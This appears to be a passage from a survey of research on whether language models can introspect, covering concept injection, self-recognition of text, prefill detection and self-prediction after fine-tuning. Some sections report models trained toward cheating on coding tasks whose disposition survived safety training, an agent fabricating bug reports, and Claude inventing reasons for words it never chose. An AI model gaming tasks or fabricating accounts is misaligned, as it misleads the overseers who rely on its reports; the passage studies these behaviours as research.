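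The same directions had much less influence on Gemma's explicit reports of what it knows. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made "yes" less likely for known names, and strengthening the known-name direction made it more likely for unknown names, but both shifts were modest. Relying on a yes-or-no question would therefore underestimate the information the model uses when it declines to answer.

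That information is also quite crude, because a model can recognise a player's name without knowing where he was born. But the signal probably depends on what the model has learned, not just on whether a name sounds obscure. When the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name direction was active more often, as expected.

### Errors that don't show in the answer

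A chat model may also have information about an error and answer anyway, which is the idea behind the title of *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found that the internal states of LLaMA models differ depending on whether they process a genuine or a fabricated answer.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a stricter test using only activations from before the answer began. They excluded questions the chat model declined, so every remaining answer was right or wrong. In Gemma 2B, a single direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That direction is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

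An AUROC of 0.73 leaves many errors undetected, but the model gave these wrong answers despite an internal signal of error that an outsider could read. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the base model, so the result can't show whether post-training stopped the signal from influencing the answer or the signal never had any influence. They also didn't remove the direction to see whether the answers changed, so the model might not use it at all.

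### Recognising its own text

Pretraining gives a model no reason to distinguish its own text from anyone else's, because it never has to continue what it has written. An assistant continues its own words all the time. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether post-trained models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They measured output entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

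H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An entropy of zero means that the model is certain of the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, which is about the entropy of an even choice between five or six tokens.

Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways besides their author, so Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a closer comparison. Five assistants answered the same 20 questions, and each model then processed all the answers, with each one placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the result is unlikely to come from one model's prose being easier to predict. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on Llama's answers as on the rest.

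The advantage for self-written text also grew with model size, from roughly zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It persisted when the researchers told all the models to write as pirates or scientists. Within Llama, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and processed the text as the default assistant.

The researchers also tracked the effect across the training stages of OLMo-3-32B. They gave each checkpoint its own text and text from other models, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no chat markers.

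| Checkpoint | Advantage for self-written text |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially absent |
| After SFT | Only in the assistant's turn; reversed in the other two formats |
| After DPO | In all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Wider in all three, most of all outside the assistant's turn |

Preference training with DPO therefore made the effect independent of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey find it surprising that SFT and DPO are enough to produce the effect, because neither method trains a model on text it generates as it learns. None of the four checkpoints isolates RLHF with a reward model, and the researchers leave open whether training on a model's own outputs could produce a different kind of recognition.

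Lower entropy on a model's own text also doesn't establish that the model recognises it. The model may be more certain simply because the text resembles what post-training made familiar. Asvin G. and Lindsey accept that familiarity contributes, and they don't know exactly how a model determines that a text is its own.

### How surprise affects certainty

Part of the explanation is a response to surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. To measure its effect, the researchers fixed a context, added one token of their choice and recorded how the entropy changed from H to H′. The results fitted

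(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

On text sampled from the model's own distribution, the average surprise S equals the entropy H, so S − H measures how much higher a token's surprise was than its expected value. The sensitivity a was similar in the base model and the assistant. β was close to zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative for the assistant in chat format.

Suppose a is 0.2 and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with 82% probability has a surprise of 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.84, while a token with 10% probability has a surprise of 2.3 and raises it to 1.26. If β is −0.3, as it might be in chat format, the entropy falls to 0.54 and 0.96 instead, so even the unlikely token leaves the model slightly more certain than before.

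Predictable tokens make the model more certain, so its next token is likely to be predictable too. Even the base model's entropy fell over the course of a passage when the researchers sampled from it at a low temperature. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that SFT could start this feedback loop by making the model more confident during the assistant's turn, without having to teach it anything about authorship.

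They also found that an internal record of surprise causally affects the model's entropy. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Pushing the model's activations towards the high-surprise averages raised its entropy, and pushing them towards the low-surprise averages lowered it.

The model also has an internal record of its own entropy, but that record failed the same kind of test. Shifting activations across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. A probe could read the model's uncertainty from this record, even though the record has little effect on that uncertainty. The intervention covered layers 4 to 20, so it doesn't rule out an effect in later layers.

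The same records show why a failed probe transfer is hard to interpret. On web text, most of the assistant's directions for entropy and surprise were similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). On the assistant's own replies, the similarities were negative. When the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed but swapped in another model's replies, the directions were nearly unrelated to those for the assistant's own replies. A single checkpoint can therefore represent entropy and surprise along different directions in different texts. A probe that works on a base model reading web pages could fail on an assistant reading its own replies, even if post-training hasn't removed the signal.

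Researchers can also check whether the pattern of distances among activations survives such a rotation. The paper's results on this conflict, with a similarity of 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text but at least 0.79 in an appendix for six of the eight quantities at one layer. The evidence that the direction changes is clearer than the evidence on how much of the pattern survives.

### A report with a different source

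Given the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", an assistant tends to settle on a topic before its first word. In 50 samples per prompt, the post-trained Llama's topics were much more concentrated than the base model's for all eight prompts. The researchers then prefilled the reply, meaning they wrote its opening words, such as "Haggis is". With this opening, the post-trained model's entropy was higher after the open prompt than after a request to describe haggis, while the base model's was lower.

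A model could in principle use this rise in uncertainty to report that someone had tampered with its reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by telling Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asking it, after its answer, whether there had been one. Llama reliably detected short prefills in five of the eight domains, where it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

As a model processes a prompt, it stores information about each token and uses it when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored information for "Think of a food" with that for "Describe haggis", without changing the written answer. The probability of "prefilled" then fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the other. When the model had freely chosen another topic, the same replacement could instead make it report a prefill that had never happened, in all eight domains.

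The replacement worked even when the researchers made it only after the answer was finished, just as the model began to assess that answer. The model therefore seems to compare the prompt's stored information with the answer at that point, rather than keep a running record of tampering. To test whether surprise was involved, the researchers split the change the replacement caused into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect.

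So one signal makes the model less certain after a prefill, and another changes its verdict. Training could strengthen the uncertainty signal without making the reports more accurate, or the reverse. The model's written reasons complicate this further. In one transcript, Llama explained that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", but the replacement can change verdicts without altering a word of the answer.

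Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intention, but it also contains the question itself. After the replacement, the model may see an answer about pizza to a question that seems to be about haggis, which any attentive reader would find suspicious. This mismatch can't explain why Llama detected the original prefills, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", but those openings could have sounded unusual. Showing the same transcripts to another model would help to establish whether Llama has privileged access. The experiment also has no base-model comparison, so it can't show at which training stage the ability appeared, whereas Macar and colleagues trace the detection of injected concepts to DPO.

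### The assistant's point of view

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares a production Claude model with its base model. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates an activation into a ranked list of words. For each word, it finds the direction that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The listed words needn't appear in the prompt or the reply.

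In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain is gone. While the post-trained model is still processing this sentence, the lens gives "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose, it gives "safe". For the base model, it gives words about pain in both cases. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, both models then offered sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was still processing the user's message.

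The researchers also looked for signs that the assistant monitors itself. They identified which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then prefilled its reply with the other one. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more so than in the base model or when the prefill was a factual error. Claude still argued for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases, whereas it corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case when the prefill was an error. If "BUT" reflects the conflict, the model has information about its own preferences that doesn't control what it says.

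In another test, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept appeared in the lens anyway, in both the base and post-trained models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. These words never appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. The researchers call this a trace of metacognition, but only tentatively, because the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

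These comparisons are again between a base model and a finished assistant, but another experiment in the paper includes a checkpoint after RLHF. The model was trained first on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on such tasks, and finally with RLHF safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the lens output after the document training. They became more common after the coding stage, and RLHF only partly reduced their frequency. The model's behaviour followed a similar pattern, with safety training correcting it in chat but not in longer coding tasks. The lens showed that a trace of the model's disposition remained after RLHF, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could report that disposition.

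The lens is limited in how well it can separate self-knowledge from willingness to report, because it detects what a model is disposed to say, and post-training teaches the model to speak as the assistant. If "damn" appears in the lens, it may reflect only what the assistant persona is likely to say next, not a separate record of failure. The paper finds the same kind of word-related representations in the base model, before any RLHF, but without the assistant's perspective.

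A further experiment suggests that training a model only on what it would say about its conduct can also change that conduct, even when the model never says it. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach it reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model changed nothing, so most of the improvement depended on those representations.

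## Planting a concept and asking whether the model notices

In concept injection, researchers create the internal state themselves, so they don't need a probe to check the model's report of it. The method has also given the clearest evidence that preference training can make such reports more accurate, although the training used was DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

### How a trial works

The experimenters first need a vector that represents a concept. For bread, Macar and colleagues give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, at the last token before its reply. They then subtract the average of the activations recorded in the same way for 100 unrelated words.

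Next, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The model answers "Ok", and they ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On an injection trial, they add the vector v to the activations h at the chosen layer, with a strength α:

h ← h + α × v

On control trials, the researchers inject nothing. A second language model grades the answers. An answer counts as a detection if it coherently claims to have noticed an injected thought, and as an identification if it also names the right concept. If the answer mentions the concept, such as bread, before claiming to notice an injected thought, it doesn't count as an identification, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

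The prompt is the same on injection and control trials, so the model can't tell from it which kind of trial it is in. If it says "yes" more often on injection trials, the change in its activations must be the cause. Detections count as hits on injection trials and as false alarms on control trials, and the rates of the two are enough to calculate d′ and the criterion c. The experiment doesn't show how the injection leads to the "yes", and most objections to the method concern that step.

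### What Claude models reported

Jack Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, testing nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept on about 20% of trials when it was injected about two-thirds of the way through the network at the best strength. The production models made no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

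Explaining the set-up to the model helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Random vectors also had to be much larger than concept vectors before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

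Another experiment tested whether the model's reports about its intentions depend on earlier activations. Lindsey prefilled Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations before the prefilled word, Claude more often claimed it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The report therefore depended on an internal state, but it was false, because Claude had never chosen the word. This test worked best at a different layer from the detection test, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms.

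The results varied with post-training. Base models had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none detected real injections more often than it raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a production model's pretraining but have post-training designed to avoid refusals. Some often reported injections that had not happened, while others, including the Claude 3 Opus variant, had clearly more correct detections than false alarms. Some older production models tended to decline the task, and their helpful-only counterparts did better. Post-training evidently affects these reports, but comparisons between commercial models can't show which stage is responsible.

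### Gates and evidence in Gemma

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, ran the experiment on open models. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, which detected them 38.2% of the time on average, with no false alarms. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time (garlic every time) and never detected 63 others, including silk. It was generally best at detecting vivid, concrete concepts, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 was best at abstract nouns such as "justice".

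The absence of false alarms also depends on the prompt. Each question begins with a trial number, and there were no false alarms with numbers 1 to 10. But "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples when nobody had injected anything.

Gemma was less reliable at naming what it had detected. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for the concepts it rarely detected and 66.1% for those it detected most often. Detection was most frequent when the researchers injected in the middle layers. When they wrote the start of the answer, ending with "The thought is about", Gemma was best at completing it after injections in late layers. Late injections can easily produce the right word, since adding a bread vector near the output makes the word "bread" more likely.

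The researchers used transcoders to trace how detection works. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but break down the computation inside a layer into recognisable features. The researchers found two important groups of these features.

Gate features push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows stronger. When the researchers reset up to 200 gates to their control values during injection trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into control trials, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

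Evidence carriers sit in earlier layers than the gates and reduce the gates' activity. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers responds to a different direction of change. Some are specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds when "granite" is injected, while others respond to interjections in informal text. Resetting carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, and resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

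Injecting a concept therefore seems to make the model answer "yes" by suppressing its default "no". When the researchers reset the features that push most strongly towards "Yes", they found no measurable effect on detection.

The gates respond much more weakly to injections in the base model, and Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the mechanism. However, they read both models with transcoders trained on the chat version, which may fit the base model less well. They also tested whole layers without transcoders and found no layer in the base model that detection depended on. But the base model's answers don't distinguish injection trials from control trials, so there was little detection to trace to any layer.

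### The stage at which detection appears

The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 39.5–41.7% of injection trials and on 42.3% of control trials, so its d′ is about zero. The chat version has almost the same hit rate, 38.2%, but no recorded false alarms. A stricter response criterion alone can't produce this pattern, because a model with a d′ of zero would lose hits along with false alarms. Even if the chat version's true false-alarm rate were 3%, its d′ would be about 1.6. Post-training made Gemma's reports more sensitive to injections as well as more cautious.

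Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible training stage by comparing released checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base and SFT checkpoints both had high false-alarm rates and didn't accurately distinguish trials with a planted concept from trials without one. The DPO checkpoint was the first to combine a false-alarm rate near zero with a moderate hit rate.

They then tested which part of DPO mattered. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, they trained a small set of added weights on 5,000 preference pairs and changed one element of the training at a time. The scores are the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

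| Training added to the SFT checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| A different loss contrasting the two answers, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
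| DPO with chosen and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |

Every run with a noticeably positive score trained on consistently labelled pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce such a score, and neither did adding a KL penalty. The subject of the pairs mattered less. The model could still discriminate when any one subject was left out, with scores from +8.3 to +14.2, and training on a single subject gave scores from +3.8 for safety data to +14.9 for multilingual data. Because the score for safety data was low, the ability probably doesn't come mainly from examples of refusing.

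Nothing in the preference pairs records what is happening inside OLMo, and Macar and colleagues don't identify the mechanism that makes this training work.

The SFT checkpoint may already have usable evidence of injections, hidden by a habit of saying "yes". Its score is negative, meaning it claims detection less often when there is an injection, so its answers do depend on the injection. The grading might explain this, because strong injections garble answers and the judge counts garbled answers as non-detections. Researchers could check by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on every trial at each checkpoint, instead of relying only on the graded answers.

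The effect also depended on the training settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 in OLMo's DPO training removed it, leaving a score of −0.3. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the base version of Gemma, their best run scored +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat version. Most of the chat version's ability must therefore depend on more data or other training stages that they could not reproduce.

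None of their training runs used a reward model. RLHF rewards a model for answers it has written itself, so it could strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged the effect DPO had here. OLMo's last stage is reinforcement learning, but it starts from a checkpoint that can already detect injections, so that stage doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could create the ability.

The assistant persona also affects detection. Gemma detected fewer injections but still made no false alarms when the researchers removed the dialogue roles or asked the "user" to do the detecting. When they recast the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, it began to report injections that had not happened.

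### Detection without the refusal direction

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having internal states. They removed the refusal direction from Gemma's chat version and repeated the test at a weaker injection strength of 2. Hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injection trials on which Gemma detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. In a smaller replication, removing the refusal direction helped in all five models, while removing a random direction mostly did not.

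They describe the original model as having an ability that its ordinary answers don't show. The figures support that description but don't establish whether the model became more sensitive to injections or only more willing to report them. After the change, d′ is z(0.638) − z(0.073), or 1.81. Before the change, d′ is undefined because z(0) is minus infinity. The table below shows what follows from several possible values of the true false-alarm rate. These calculations use the published rates and are not results from the paper.

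| True false-alarm rate before | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 1.81 | 2.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 0.55 |

The criterion falls sharply in every row. Sensitivity falls in the first row, barely changes in the second and rises in the other two. At a true rate of 0.1%, almost all of the effect would be a greater tendency to say "yes".

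The upper limit that the recorded zero puts on the true false-alarm rate depends on the number of control trials. It takes about 600 control trials without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Macar and colleagues don't state how many control trials they ran for this comparison. Their five-model replication used 10 for each setting, and zero false alarms in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

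A false-alarm rate of 7.3% also matters more outside the experiment. With injections on half of the trials, about 90% of the altered model's reports of an injection would be correct. If only one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, about 8% of those reports would be correct.

Removing the refusal direction did not change how the gates responded to injections. Gemma's tendency to answer "no" therefore has at least one source besides its habit of refusing.

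### A trained vector and its side effects

Macar and colleagues also tried to improve detection by training a single vector, which they added to the activations on every trial, with or without an injection. They kept the model's weights fixed. The training data covered 400 concepts. The target answer was a statement identifying the injected concept on injection trials and a denial of any injection on control trials.

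On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct naming of detected concepts by 54.7 points, without adding false alarms. A single vector has little room to store a new detector, and this one helped even when concepts were injected at later layers than its own. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mostly brings out an existing ability. It also includes a general "YES" component and suppresses the main gate, which fits that conclusion.

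The vector improved Gemma's reports of injected concepts, but it didn't improve other kinds of self-report. The researchers asked Gemma whether it had written its previous reply or someone had prefilled it. With the vector, it detected 16.1% of prefilled replies, down from 36.3%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Calculated as before, d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88 and c rose from 0.97 to 1.43, so Gemma became less able to tell its own replies from prefilled ones and more inclined to claim a reply as its own.

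Gemma also became less likely to report what had influenced its answers. When a hint in the prompt changed its answer to a question from MMLU, a broad academic test, its reasoning mentioned the hint 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%. On harder science questions, the rate fell from 44.6% to 19.4%. Its answers were about half as long in both cases. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the short, assertive sentences in the training data. A model can therefore improve greatly on one test of introspection while getting worse on others, which is a reason not to treat the injection test as a measure of general self-knowledge.

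### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to agree with anything. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections pushed the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models, but says larger ones may not have it.

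To check whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say "yes", researchers usually ask it unrelated questions with obvious answers. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Claude say "yes" to such questions more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 such questions and found little sign of a general push toward "yes".

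However, percentages can hide a general bias toward "yes". Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 80, whatever the question. If a model would otherwise say "yes" 0.8% of the time, the injection raises that to 39%. If the starting rate is 0.001%, as it might be for "Can humans breathe underwater?", the new rate is only 0.08%, and an experimenter would see no change. Lederman and Mahowald have better evidence against such a bias, because they also tracked the ratio of "yes" to "no" through the network's layers. On the unrelated questions, injections left this ratio at or below its normal level in most layers. On the question about injected thoughts, they often raised it to between 10 and 1,000 times its normal level in the middle layers, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no".

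Their controls that stayed closer to the original prompt were less reassuring. In these, they kept the wording about trials and controls but asked about something absurd instead of an injected thought. With injections at one layer and strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model about as often as one into itself.

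At the layers that Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable, the model still detected its own injections at a higher rate than any of these. Some of the hits must still come from a tendency to accept strange claims in this kind of experiment. The estimated sensitivity, d′, depends heavily on which control is used to set the false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 50%, d′ would be 2.6 for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 0.55 for a rate of 29%.

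Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no questions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a sentence-localisation test in which the model has to say which of several sentences the experimenters altered internally. A push towards "yes" doesn't help it choose. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet himself found that a model could do better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer. Their own work on Gemma provides another argument. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects, they subtracted one concept's vector from the other's and injected the result in both directions. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs, although a vector that worked only by pushing the model towards "yes" should stop working when reversed.

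### Reports that bypass the state

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise a different objection, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention may cause both an internal state and an accurate report of it, without the state causing the report. For example, if an intervention pushes a model into saying "love", the model could accurately report that it is thinking about love even if it had no access to that state.

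Macar and colleagues report that Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test for ruling out that the injected vector produces the answer directly, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injected thought. The circuit in Gemma supports their view. The injection affects the answer through a long chain of features that respond to the disturbance, and resetting those features removes much of the effect. Identification is a weaker test because the bread vector can produce the word "bread" by itself.

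*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the detections are accurate but questions whether the model is representing its own state as a state. It might instead be reacting to an irregularity in its processing and then reporting that reaction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspective access as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. An anomaly detector meets that standard. The objection still limits what the experiments can show about other states, because an anomaly detector might respond only to states that are out of place.

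### Whether the text looks wrong

A third explanation is probability matching. Injecting a bread vector makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread, but the conversation is about an experiment. The model might assign this text a low probability, infer from this that something is wrong, and report an injection without having direct access to the injected state.

According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald's evidence shows that probability matching explains only some of the behaviour. That evidence came partly from comparing questions about the model itself with questions about another model in a transcript. At early layers, Qwen reported far more injections into itself than into the other model, which Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted as direct access.

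They have since lost confidence in this interpretation. Their prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, its reports dropped to a similar level. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen's reports about itself were still often more frequent, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by probability matching. They replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". Neither Qwen nor Llama gave any false alarms, so an odd word in the conversation wasn't enough to produce a report. The word should have made the text fit the injected concept better, so simple probability matching would predict fewer detections. Instead, detections became more frequent at many layers, by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen. This result is suggestive at best, because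 a single word changes the fit of the whole conversation only a little.

The experiment also separated detection from identification, because the word improved identification more at every layer. Other results support this distinction. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept had been injected. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into its answer, and correct ones after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, then guess the content.

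### Detections that don't reach the answer

A model can also deny an injection despite having evidence of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. When they later asked about the injection, the model had to rely on what it had stored about the earlier tokens. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so the model couldn't detect the injection from its own words.

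With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Calculated from these averages, d′ rose from 0.13 to 2.15 with no change to the model's weights.

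They also applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. Signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. The last two or three layers weakened the signal considerably.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also checked whether injection made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Answers to plain factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. In some conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injections. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the kind of vector the researchers inject.

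The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits of information, and the document raised the amount from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't show that the model recognises the injection, because the vector may just make the concept's name more probable.

These results complicate comparisons between training stages. A researcher who gave Qwen only the plain question would conclude that it can barely detect injections. That question might also understate what OLMo's base and SFT checkpoints can detect, in which case DPO may have made existing evidence easier to express. There may be no single prompt that is fair to every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

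A model may fail to report some states whatever the prompt. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where the answer forms. The model could be trained to name the state without error, so the state was available to report. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of it than matched controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

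### Planted states and natural ones

Lindsey points out that models never encounter concept injection in training, so the experiments may understate or overstate what they can do in ordinary use. A model might be better at reporting states it has had some reason to track, such as doubt about an answer.

It could equally be worse, because the mechanism in Gemma responds to activity that doesn't fit the context. An injected thought about garlic in a conversation about neural networks fits very badly. A model's uncertainty about the population of a village arises from the question itself, so it fits the context and the gates may not open. A test of natural states would need cases where the prompt stays the same but the state differs, such as repeated attempts at one question in which the model's internal confidence varies.

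## Changing behaviour and checking whether self-reports follow

Fine-tuning is closer to RLHF than concept injection is, because it changes a model's behaviour beyond a single conversation. Researchers can train a model to behave in a new way using examples that never describe the behaviour, then ask the model about itself in a fresh conversation. For example, they might train it on hundreds of choices in which it takes a gamble over a safe payment, then ask how it feels about risk.

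If the model still calls itself cautious, its self-description is out of date. If it now calls itself a risk-taker, it can't have copied the answer from the new training examples. But it may have inferred the answer from them, as an outsider reading them could. Most of the disagreement about these experiments concerns that possibility.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues deal with the problem by training a second model as the outsider. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about properties of its own answers, such as their second character, and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained other models on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour.

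| Model to predict | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Accuracy of a trained outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

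The self-trained models also predicted the probabilities of their answers more accurately, although their training labels left these out. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" 70% of the time, but the training label records only "a", the most likely answer. Binder and colleagues compared predicted and actual probabilities on a task of this kind. Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

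Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model would run the computation that normally produces the answer and then read off the character. Self-simulation gives a model real information about itself, but it needn't involve any monitoring. A person asked whether their answer to 17 + 6 would be even adds the numbers, much as Moran's believer answers a question about their own belief by thinking about geopolitics.

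It would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. A model can compute a one-word answer before it writes anything, but not a whole story. Llama could predict its own sycophancy, measured by whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, but it had no advantage over another model. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

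### After the answers change

Binder and colleagues then took a GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict its own behaviour, and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these new examples asked the model about itself. In their illustration, the model must continue a list of countries. Its answer changes from "Somalia" to "China", so the second character changes from "o" to "h".

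On new prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its self-reports had partly followed the change in behaviour, even though nobody had updated the labels, but about 43% of the predictions matched neither behaviour. Self-simulation would produce this result because the simulation runs on the same altered weights as the behaviour.

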